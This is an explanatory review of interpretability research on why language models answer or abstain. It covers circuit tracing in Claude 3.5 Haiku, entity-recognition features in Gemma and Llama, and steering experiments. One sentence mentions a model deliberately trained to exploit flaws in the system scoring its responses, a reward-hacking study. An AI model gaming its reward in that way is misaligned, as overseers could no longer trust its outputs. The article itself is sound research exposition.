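# Why Language Models Answer or Abstain: Mechanistic Evidence and Whether a Default-Refusal Circuit Is General

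## What it means for abstention to be a model's default

A language model that lacks the information to answer a question can abstain, which means declining to give a substantive answer, for example by replying "I don't know". It can also hallucinate, or produce a fluent, confident answer that is false or unsupported. Some researchers call this confabulation. The same question can lead to either response.

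*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". This was a guess, because the model had no information about anyone of that name. When the researchers changed only the format of the prompt, putting the matter as a user's question to an assistant, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

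Models also differ in whether they answer the same question. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked six widely used open models about more than 60,000 nonexistent technical terms, events, works and places. They built these by recombining pieces of real names and terms ("entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner") and kept only those that never occur in a text corpus of over two trillion tokens. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave a substantive reply 73.3% of the time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time. A difference in knowledge cannot explain this gap, because no model can know anything about a thing that does not exist. The items did not include people, but the same reasoning applies to invented people.

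The figures do not support the conclusion that Llama abstains by default and Gemma answers by default. To explain why, we first need some background on what happens inside these models, and then a definition of "default".

### Two reasons to decline

A model can decline a request because it does not have the answer or because the request is harmful, and the two refusals often read alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, separate them with matched prompts. One template is "How can I find the phone number for" followed by a target. The right response is a knowledge-based refusal if the target is fictional, since there is no number to know, and a safety refusal if the target is real and sensitive. Each prompt has a near-identical partner that the model ought to answer. Son and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of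 refusal share some of their mechanism but differ in recognisable ways.

The dispute about defaults concerns knowledge-based refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identifies these refusals by the reason the model gives, such as a lack of information or of access to a database. *AbstentionBench* (2025) defines abstention more broadly. It also counts replies that express high uncertainty or point out a fault in the question, but not replies that answer the question as written with no caveat. These definitions affect measured abstention rates, which is one reason to be careful when comparing figures from different papers.

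### How a model arrives at a reply

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would fit as the next token. It then outputs a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In ordinary text, the name of a sport almost always follows a phrase like "plays the sport of", so this training rewards guessing. Developers then train the network further to act as an assistant, which produces a chat model, and at this stage they try to discourage guessing. They do not write a rule for when to abstain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training and that these strategies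 are inscrutable even to the developers. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a chat model has a default.

Nearly all of these networks are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes information within each position. Every component adds its output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits.

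Because the components work by addition, one can ask how much each of them contributed to a decision. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, do this for the choice between answering and abstaining. They take the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtract the highest logit among tokens that could begin an abstention:

Δ(x) = z_answer(x) − z_abstain(x)

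Here x is the prompt. This is the answer-abstain margin (their own name for it is the commit-abstain margin). At zero or above, the model leans towards answering; below zero, towards abstaining. They compute it before the model has produced a single word, which might seem too early, but across ten models its sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases on average. They then split the margin into parts:

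Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ v_k(x)

Each v_k is the contribution of one attention head or MLP layer, positive if it pushes towards an answer and negative if it pushes towards abstention, and κ collects a few leftover terms. The split is exact only if we hold the network's final rescaling step fixed, which is the usual approximation.

A single neuron tends to contribute to several unrelated computations, so many researchers study features instead of components. Features are directions or units inside the model that become active for one recognisable concept. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features. Ferrando and colleagues used one to find a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on names such as LeBron James, and another that is active on invented names such as "Wilson Brown".

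### Finding a signal and showing that it matters

A pattern inside the model that occurs alongside abstention may cause it or may be a by-product. Different methods provide evidence about these two possibilities.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, for example to predict whether the model is about to refuse. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it, as Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A probe can also succeed by detecting superficial cues in the question. Kazei trained one on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to detect questions about events after the model's training data ended, and it was right 98.2% of the time. But a classifier that used only the text of the question reached 94 to 95%, largely because the questions mention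 a year.

Causal evidence requires an intervention. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction d to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

where x is now the residual-stream vector and α sets the strength of the push. If the model starts refusing questions that it used to answer, the direction is enough to produce refusals. Ablation works the other way round: the experimenter removes a feature or component and looks for what changes, which shows whether the behaviour depended on it. The two sorts of evidence can come apart. Kazei found an apology-related feature that was active on 97% of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals, about as good a correlate as one could ask for. Adding its direction to the residual stream did not produce a single apologetic opening.

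Steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction will disturb its output, so a steering result is weak evidence without a baseline. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, compared the effect of their features with that of ten random ones.

### A definition of "default"

A deliberately crude model makes the idea of a default precise. Suppose that a chat model computes an abstention score for each question:

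score = b + u (if it does not recognise the entity) − k (if it does)

and that it abstains whenever the score is above zero. The number u is the strength of a signal of unfamiliarity, which promotes abstention. The number k is the strength of a signal of recognition, which inhibits it. What remains when neither signal is present is b, and the sign of b is the default.

Two models with very different settings can behave in exactly the same way:

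| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | −1 |
| u | 0 | 3 |
| k | 3 | 0 |
| Score on an unrecognised entity | +2, abstains | +2, abstains |
| Score on a recognised entity | −1, answers | −1, answers |
| Score with both signals removed | +2, abstains | −1, answers |

Suppose Model A abstains unless recognition stops it, while Model B answers unless unfamiliarity stops it. Both would answer questions about famous people and abstain on questions about invented ones, so a user could not tell them apart by asking such questions.

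The same problem arises for any b between −1 and 2. Setting u to 2 − b and k to 1 + b gives the same scores on recognised and unrecognised entities. Behaviour therefore fixes the sum of u and k at 3 but does not determine b, which could be positive or negative.

Removing a signal can show which default a model has. If the recognition signal is removed when the prompt contains a famous name, Model A's score rises from −1 to +2 and it abstains, while Model B still answers. If the unfamiliarity signal is removed when the name is invented, Model A still abstains, but Model B now answers. A neutral prompt that triggers neither signal would also work, though such prompts are hard to write because a question is nearly always about something. Steering with the unfamiliarity signal can show that the pathway exists, but it doesn't measure the default, because if unfamiliarity has any effect on abstention,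 adding enough of it will make the model abstain whatever the value of b.

This is why the PhantomBench figures leave the question open. Llama 3.1 8B, with its 7.3%, could be built like Model A or Model B. More suggestively, Jung and Gonen find that the models that abstain most on things that do not exist also tend to abstain more on real and common ones, and they take this as a sign of a generally higher tendency to abstain. A larger b would have that effect because it raises the score on every question, but so would a stronger u together with a weaker k. The abstention rates cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

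A default is also not the same as what a model does most often. If people only ask Model A about celebrities, it will never abstain. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Kazei recorded refusals on 62.9% of questions for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B. This is a large difference in policy, but each rate depends not only on b but also on how obscure the questions are and how strong both signals are.

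A claim about a default also needs to specify which prompts it covers, because we have no reason to expect b to be the same for every kind of prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed when it was completing a sentence and abstained when it was answering a user, so any default it has must be specific to the chat format. Wording probably matters too. Across the six models in PhantomBench, the rate of substantive replies was 16.2% for questions about whether a thing exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means, which assume that it exists. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models on real and invented people and artefacts, with an instruction to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. That instruction presumably favours abstention even before recognition has any effect.

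The quantity b cannot be read off the equation of Nguyen and colleagues, because it differs from κ, which looks like the constant term. An attention head that pushes towards abstention by the same amount on every chat prompt is part of the default, but in the equation it is one of the v_k. Finding b requires establishing which contributions stay the same when the signs of knowledge and ignorance change.

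### Three hypotheses

The question arose in March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues reported that chat prompts in general activate a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also reported that features for known entities inhibit this group. Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, therefore described declining to speculate as Claude's default behaviour.

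Later work on other models has produced rival accounts, and the evidence can be held against three hypotheses.

1. Abstention by default. On chat prompts b is positive, and the model answers only when recognition inhibits the abstention. This is how Lindsey and colleagues interpret Claude 3.5 Haiku.
2. Answering by default. Here b is negative, and the model abstains only when some cue triggers it. The cue might be an unfamiliar name, or a date later than the training data. Kazei proposes this for Qwen3-1.7B and presents it as the reverse of what others had reported for Claude and Gemma.
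3. No fixed default. Two pathways compete, one promoting an answer and the other an abstention, and b is either close to zero or changes sign from one sort of prompt to another. The work of Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to this, since they find components pushing the margin in both directions in all ten of their models.

The hypotheses also imply different causes of hallucination. If abstention is the default, a hallucination requires an inhibitor to act when it should not, typically because the model recognises a name but lacks the fact needed to answer. If answering is the default, a hallucination requires no misfire, because the model attempts an answer whenever no cue triggers abstention, even if it lacks the fact. If two pathways compete, the push towards abstention may well have been present but too weak. Efforts to reduce hallucinations would therefore focus on what recognition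 can switch off in the first case, which cues trigger abstention in the second, and the balance between the pathways in the third.

Each hypothesis could also be true of some models. Kazei suspects this, and suggests the training that turns a base model into a chat model determines which pathway becomes the default.

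## Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The hypothesis that models abstain by default comes from a few prompts that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, a method that maps which features led a model to produce a particular token. The map describes an imitation of the model, and several choices made in drawing it affect what it can show about default abstention. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

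### From a prompt to a map of features

The researchers begin by training a second network, called a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses features that are mostly inactive, but it imitates a computation: it receives what goes into an MLP layer and tries to reproduce what comes out. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ:

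a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of the MLP's output. W_enc and W_dec are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in the approximation and the use of many features at once.

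The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. It reproduced the model's computation with a normalised error of 21.7%. The researchers trained it on fine-tuning data as well as ordinary text. The fine-tuning data probably matters for studying abstention, because Lindsey and colleagues found very few features for refusing harmful requests in dictionaries trained on pretraining data alone.

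For each prompt, the researchers then build a "local replacement model". They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and add its errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns, which record how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token, and the network's rescaling factors. By construction, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

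Once these quantities are frozen, features affect one another linearly, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges that arrive at it, so the graph splits its activity into contributions, much as Nguyen and colleagues split the answer-abstain margin. A negative edge means that the source inhibits the target. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It typically removes about nine nodes in ten, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

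That often leaves hundreds of nodes, which people have to interpret. They read samples of text on which a feature is active, label the feature and group it with others that seem to play the same role. One such group is labelled "Can't answer". Ameisen and colleagues accept that this grouping is somewhat subjective. They also report that they mislabelled features for simple addition when they relied on text samples alone, and they expect the problem to be worse for something like refusal. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

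The graph describes the replacement model, so any conclusions drawn from it about Claude are only hypotheses. To test them, the researchers change the activity of a group of features in the original model and measure the effects on other features and on the reply. The effects on the reply are better evidence than the effects on other features, because the technique holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph, even if the graph is wrong about how Claude works.

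Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which is a problem when studying a mechanism thought to work by being switched off. When Claude answers a question about a famous person, the features for abstaining might not appear in the graph. The researchers therefore compared paired prompts about known and unknown people, and followed the features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

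### Known and unknown names

For the chat prompt about Michael Batkin, Lindsey and colleagues traced the first token of Claude's apology and found two routes through the graph. In one, features related to sports activated features that promote naming a sport. In the other, the "can't answer" features promoted an apology, and this effect outweighed the first. The "can't answer" features are active on text in which an assistant questions a request's premise or explains that it has too little information to respond.

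Two groups of features helped activate the "can't answer" group. The first is active on Human/Assistant prompts in general, and its direct connection to the "can't answer" group is the basis for saying that Claude abstains by default. The second, a group of "unknown name" features, received input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a feature for first names in general, which suggests that Claude also treats any name as unfamiliar by default.

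When the question was about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were now all inactive or less active. Features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Two routes promoted the reply, one from Jordan to basketball and the other from the word "sport" to the names of sports in general.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he did not co-write it. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Claude apologised and said it had no reliable information about a specific paper.

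The graph for Batson resembled the one for Batkin. Chat features and two apparent "unknown name" features promoted the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features were active. But on the question about Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.

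This suggests that Claude gave the false citation because recognising Karpathy's name kept it from abstaining, even though recognising a researcher is different from knowing the title of one of their papers. Once it started to answer, the model produced the title of a famous deep learning paper, a reasonable guess for a deep learning researcher.

If this is right, the label "known answer" overstates what the features track, because features that tracked whether Claude had the answer should have been inactive on the Karpathy question. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's knowledge or just a guess based on how familiar the name is. One wrong title also doesn't establish that Claude lacked the knowledge, since Karpathy has written papers and the model may have learned a correct title but failed to retrieve it.

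### What the interventions did

If the graphs are right, activating the recognition features should make Claude answer, and inhibiting them should make it abstain. The researchers tried both, and also intervened on the features for abstaining.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
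| Michael Batkin | Inhibit "unknown name" or "can't answer" | Claude names a sport, again often chess |
| Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" | Claude hallucinates, and the effect strengthens with the activation |
| Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | Abstention features become more active, and Claude eventually refuses |
| Michael Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" | Claude sometimes replies with a word that suggests uncertainty |
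| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | Claude does not refuse |

The results for Batkin, Batson and Karpathy fit the account well. Recognition seems to suppress abstention in this model, at least on these questions, and the researchers could shift the reply toward either answering or abstaining.

The interventions had less consistent effects on the Jordan prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "known answer" features, Claude only sometimes expressed uncertainty, and it used words like "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" rather than the full apology it gave about Batkin. Activating the "unknown name" features did not lead to a refusal, which they describe as unexpected, although the same features had promoted abstention on the Batkin prompt. They generally needed interventions much stronger than the features' activity on the original prompts, and they conclude that the features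 and connections they identified capture only part of the mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues report that to change a reply, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original value, because setting them to zero does too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph describes it correctly, so they need to overcompensate. This is plausible, since a group of features chosen by hand could easily miss others that do the same job. A more worrying possibility is that a strong intervention changes the reply through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for unknown entities greatly increased abstention only when they set it beyond its natural range.

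### Whether the results establish a default

Strong interventions make a default harder to measure. Models C and D are two more settings of the crude model of abstention, where b is the default, u the signal of unfamiliarity and k the signal of recognition. By default, C abstains and D answers.

| | Model C: b = 1, u = 1, k = 3 | Model D: b = −1, u = 3, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | +2, abstains | +2, abstains |
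| Known name | −2, answers | −2, answers |
| Unknown name, u set to zero | +1, abstains | −1, answers |
| Unknown name, u set to −2 times its value | −1, answers | −7, answers |
| Known name, k set to zero | +1, abstains | −1, answers |
| Known name, k set to −2 times its value | +7, abstains | +1, abstains |
| Known name, u added at its usual strength | −1, answers | +1, abstains |

Setting a signal to zero distinguishes Models C and D, as it did Models A and B, but setting it to a strongly negative value does not. Claude named a sport when the researchers inhibited the "unknown name" features on the Batkin prompt. This would be evidence that Claude answers by default if they had only set the signal to zero, but with stronger inhibition Model C would also name a sport. Similarly, Claude eventually refused in the Karpathy case when the researchers inhibited recognition "substantially", but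 this doesn't show that Claude refuses by default, because Model D would also refuse.

The unexpected result for Jordan is more informative. Adding the unfamiliarity signal at its usual strength makes Model D abstain on a known name, but Model C still answers, as Claude did. The result therefore slightly favours a positive default, even though it seems the hardest to reconcile with the published account. It deserves little weight because the "unknown name" group may contain only a fraction of the features that signal unfamiliarity in Claude.

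The "can't answer" features can be active by default without making abstention the default reply. The graph for Batkin shows that the chat format pushes these features up, but not that this push would be enough to beat the features that promote an answer. On both prompts where Claude abstained, the "unknown name" features pushed in the same direction as the chat format. Perhaps the chat format contributes a little and unfamiliar names contribute the rest. This would be closer to the hypothesis of two competing pathways, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the sports route as "outvoted".

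The difference between these possibilities may not matter much for questions about people. If Claude treats every name as unfamiliar until it recognises it, then the signal u is present for every unrecognised name, and the effective default for such questions is b + u. This sum was evidently positive on the Batkin and Batson prompts. The evidence that Claude abstains by default is therefore stronger for questions about people than for chat prompts in general.

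Lindsey and colleagues infer the general claim from connections in a small number of graphs. Elsewhere in the same paper, they check a similar claim more directly. They studied a different model, which Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and suspected that a feature related to those flaws was active whenever the model acted as an assistant. The feature was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, and on only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. They do not report such a count for the "can't answer" features.

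### How far to trust the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the replacement model's workings match the original's. To test this, they removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the feature's influence in the graph. The correlation was 0.72, so a strong influence in the graph usually corresponds to a real effect. They also perturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.8 (identical directions would give 1), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

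These tests measure typical accuracy, not whether a given edge is correct, and the claim about a default depends heavily on the edge from the general chat features to the "can't answer" group. Cross-layer transcoders have a known weakness with direct edges like this one. Because a feature can write to all later layers, a chain of several steps can appear as a single step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an analogy between capitals and countries. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer.

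In that example the shortcut is mostly a convenience, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that it can also mislead. In a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew, cross-layer transcoders represented deep circuits as sums of shallow ones, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but the direct edge in Claude could conceal intermediate steps, some of which might depend on what the user has asked. The push towards abstention would then depend on the question and would not be a default for all chat prompts.

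A graph can show that an attention head carried information from the name to the position where the reply begins, but it cannot show why the head attended to the name, because the method freezes attention patterns. In some cases, the missing explanation is the important one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its choice of "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The interventions also keep attention patterns fixed. If recognising a name changes what Claude's attention heads attend to, and this affects whether it abstains, neither the graphs nor the interventions would show it.

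Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They offer these cases as existence proofs, which is a fair way to defend the claim that recognition can inhibit abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since one good example is enough. But four names and two kinds of question cannot establish that abstention is the default across a whole class of prompts. Claude may decide whether to abstain in some other way on the prompts where the method failed.

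Several organisations have replicated and extended circuit tracing in a collaboration published by Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research. But as of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the hallucination experiments on a later Claude model. It is therefore unknown whether the mechanism still exists in Anthropic's newer models, which differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku in capability and training.

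### "I don't know" in the role of a child

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) returns to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a case in which the model abstained on a question it could answer. When told "You are a preschool student" and asked for the square root of 27, Claude replied that it didn't know, that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups, and that it would rather play with blocks or colour. Without the instruction, or when told to be a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

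The attribution graph shows a path from "preschool student" to features for children of preschool age, and then to features for speaking as a child. Some of the features for speaking as a child are active on examples of children talking, and others on examples of an assistant playing a role on request. Together they increased the activity of "I don't know" features. When asked an unrelated question about its age, Claude normally explained that it was an AI created by Anthropic. When the researcher steered with one of the role-play features at three times its strength, Claude said that it was five years old.

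A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also contributed to the abstention. It was not enough by itself, because it was also active when Claude played the graduate student, who answered anyway. It was inactive when the preschool student was asked about the square root of 25 and answered. Activating it on that question made the preschool student more likely to refuse.

The update presents these as preliminary results from a single graph, to be treated like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It does not establish that the "I don't know" features are the same as the "can't answer" features of the earlier study. But if the two groups overlap, familiarity is only one of several influences on them. The crude model would then need separate terms for the role and the apparent difficulty of the problem, and the value of b would depend on which character the model is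 playing. The default that Lindsey and colleagues describe would belong to the Assistant, the character Claude plays unless a prompt gives it another.

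## Entity-recognition features in Gemma and Llama

The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is based on questions about four people. In November 2024, four months before Anthropic published that account, Ferrando and colleagues reported a search for signs of recognition in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using tens of thousands of players, films, cities and songs. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their study, published at ICLR in 2025, is the closest parallel to the Claude study in models with public weights. It provides good evidence that these models carry a signal of whether they recognise an entity. The evidence on whether they abstain by default is weaker, and the results from the smallest model suggest that it does not.

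### How a sparse autoencoder works

The transcoders in the Claude study imitate what an MLP layer computes. A sparse autoencoder has a simpler task. It takes the residual-stream vector x at one layer, turns it into a list of feature activations a(x), and tries to rebuild the same vector from that list:

a(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and the W and b terms are learned weights and constants (b_enc and b_dec have nothing to do with the default b). Training minimises

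L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second counts the active features, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss. The list has many more entries than x has dimensions, but this penalty makes training favour descriptions that use only a few, which is why a feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept.

Researchers label these features from sample texts, as they do with transcoder features. Each feature j also has a fixed direction d_j, its column in W_dec. Adding αd_j to the residual stream amounts to raising the feature's activation by α, so researchers can use the same dictionary both to label features and to steer the model.

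Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders rather than training their own. For Gemma 2, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on every layer of the base models. For Llama, they used a similar collection.

### Finding features for recognition

The entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers asked each model to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked the answers against the database. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

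These labels are better than a list of celebrities because they depend on what each model can recall. They still contain errors, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity absent from its training data. It can also have learned about an entity but fail to recall the attributes tested.

They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. Every feature received two separation scores:

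s_known = f_known − f_unknown

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

where f_known is the share of known entities on which the feature is active, and f_unknown is the share of unknown ones. To take invented numbers, a feature that is active on 450 of 500 unknown players and 50 of 500 known players has an "unknown" score of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The researchers wanted features that work for any type of entity, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. For example, a feature whose lowest score was 0.4 would rank above one that scored 0.95 on players but only 0.1 on cities. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

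In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four entity types were also in the middle layers, and the larger Gemma and Llama showed the same pattern. The top "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", the made-up film title "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song title "Turquoise Submarine". The two titles contain only ordinary words, so the feature isn't just detecting strange spellings.

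On general web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07 in any of the three models. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the features track how predictable a token is. The last word of a famous title, for example, is easy to guess from the words before it. Tokens that activated the "unknown" features did, however, tend to be modestly less predictable than average.

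Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, but the models should not recognise most of the songs.

| Model | Songs that activated the "unknown" feature | Songs that activated the "known" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

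In all three models, the "known" features tend to be more active on known entities and the "unknown" features on unknown ones, though neither Gemma model's "unknown" feature was active on much more than half of the songs.

### Steering the chat models

To test whether these features affect abstention, the researchers switched from the base models to the chat models. They turned the sentences into questions ("Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?") and asked 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. They counted refusals for lack of knowledge by searching for stock phrases. Gemma 2 2B refused some of these questions without intervention.

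| Intervention on Gemma 2 2B | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Add the "unknown" feature | Close to 100% for all four types of entity |
| Add the "known" feature | Slightly fewer |
| Remove the "unknown" direction | Far fewer |

The first two interventions are ordinary steering, applied at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The third changes the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the researchers subtracted the part that writes along the "unknown" direction d:

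W_new = W − W dᵀd

where d is a row vector of length 1. No component of the altered model can write anything along d, whatever the prompt.

Gemma 2 2B normally answers that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. With the "unknown" feature added, it replied that it could not provide real-time information, "including personal details like birthplaces". When asked about Wilson Brown, an invented player, the model normally declines to answer, but with the "known" feature added, it called him a professional baseball player and gave a date of birth.

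Ferrando and colleagues used a steering strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector at those layers. Because this was so large, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength as a control. The control can't establish that the "unknown" feature has the same effect at the strength it reaches on real prompts. This gap is serious because Che and Li later found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that needed an unnatural steering strength.

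One series of replies suggests that weaker steering can sometimes make the model abstain. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered chat model said Berlin. It declined to answer at a strength of 200, half the lowest strength in the main test, and also at 300 and 400. More steering does not always mean more abstention, though. At 500 the model began to describe him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply was barely coherent.

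The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's chat model already refused a large share of the questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known entities. Adding its "unknown" feature increased refusals and removing that feature's direction reduced them, but adding the "known" feature did not reduce them.

### The effect on factual recall

Recognition also changes how the models retrieve facts. Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from a run on a known entity into a run on an unknown one and measured how far this restored the known entity's answer. The results fit earlier research on other models. Early-layer attention heads gather the name into its last token, and later-layer heads extract facts about the entity and carry them to the position where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later-layer head in Gemma 2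 2B promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA".

These later heads attend more to the name when the model knows the entity. Adding the "unknown" feature at the name reduced their attention to it, even for known entities, and adding the "known" feature increased it. To see whether this was more than a general effect of steering, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones across 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten random features changed average attention significantly less than the feature being tested.

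| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The odd result for Gemma 2 9B may reflect the choice of feature, since its second-best "unknown" feature passed nine of the ten comparisons.

In Gemma and Llama, an unfamiliar name weakens the attention-based retrieval of facts, an effect that circuit tracing would miss because it freezes attention patterns. Weaker retrieval presumably lowers the scores of the tokens that could begin an answer, which would shift the answer-abstain margin towards abstention even if nothing promoted an apology. That would be a form of competition between two pathways. However, the attention tests used sentence completion, and Ferrando and colleagues did not check how much of the chat models' abstention arises this way.

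The entity-recognition features had only a small effect on whether Gemma 2 2B said it knew an entity. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, with instructions to answer yes or no, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. The "known" feature slightly strengthened this tendency, and the "unknown" feature weakened it for entities the model did know.

### Features that predict wrong answers

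A model can recognise an entity without knowing a particular fact about it, as Claude's false citation for Andrej Karpathy illustrated. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that predict whether the model's answer will be right. They excluded the questions the model refused, then compared feature activity at a token just before the reply between correct and wrong answers.

In Gemma 2B, an older chat model than the similarly named Gemma 2 2B, ranking answers by one feature's activation put a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one in the right order about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about missing information, such as one about a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The researchers found similar features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

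A gap of 23 points over chance is useful but modest, and nobody steered with this feature to test whether it influences the reply. If the feature does signal uncertainty, some hallucinations occur even though the signal is present, because it has too little influence to stop the answer. That would fit either a model that answers by default and has a weak trigger for abstaining, or one with two competing pathways. It is less like the Karpathy case, where recognition seemed to suppress the signs of ignorance.

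### Whether Gemma abstains by default

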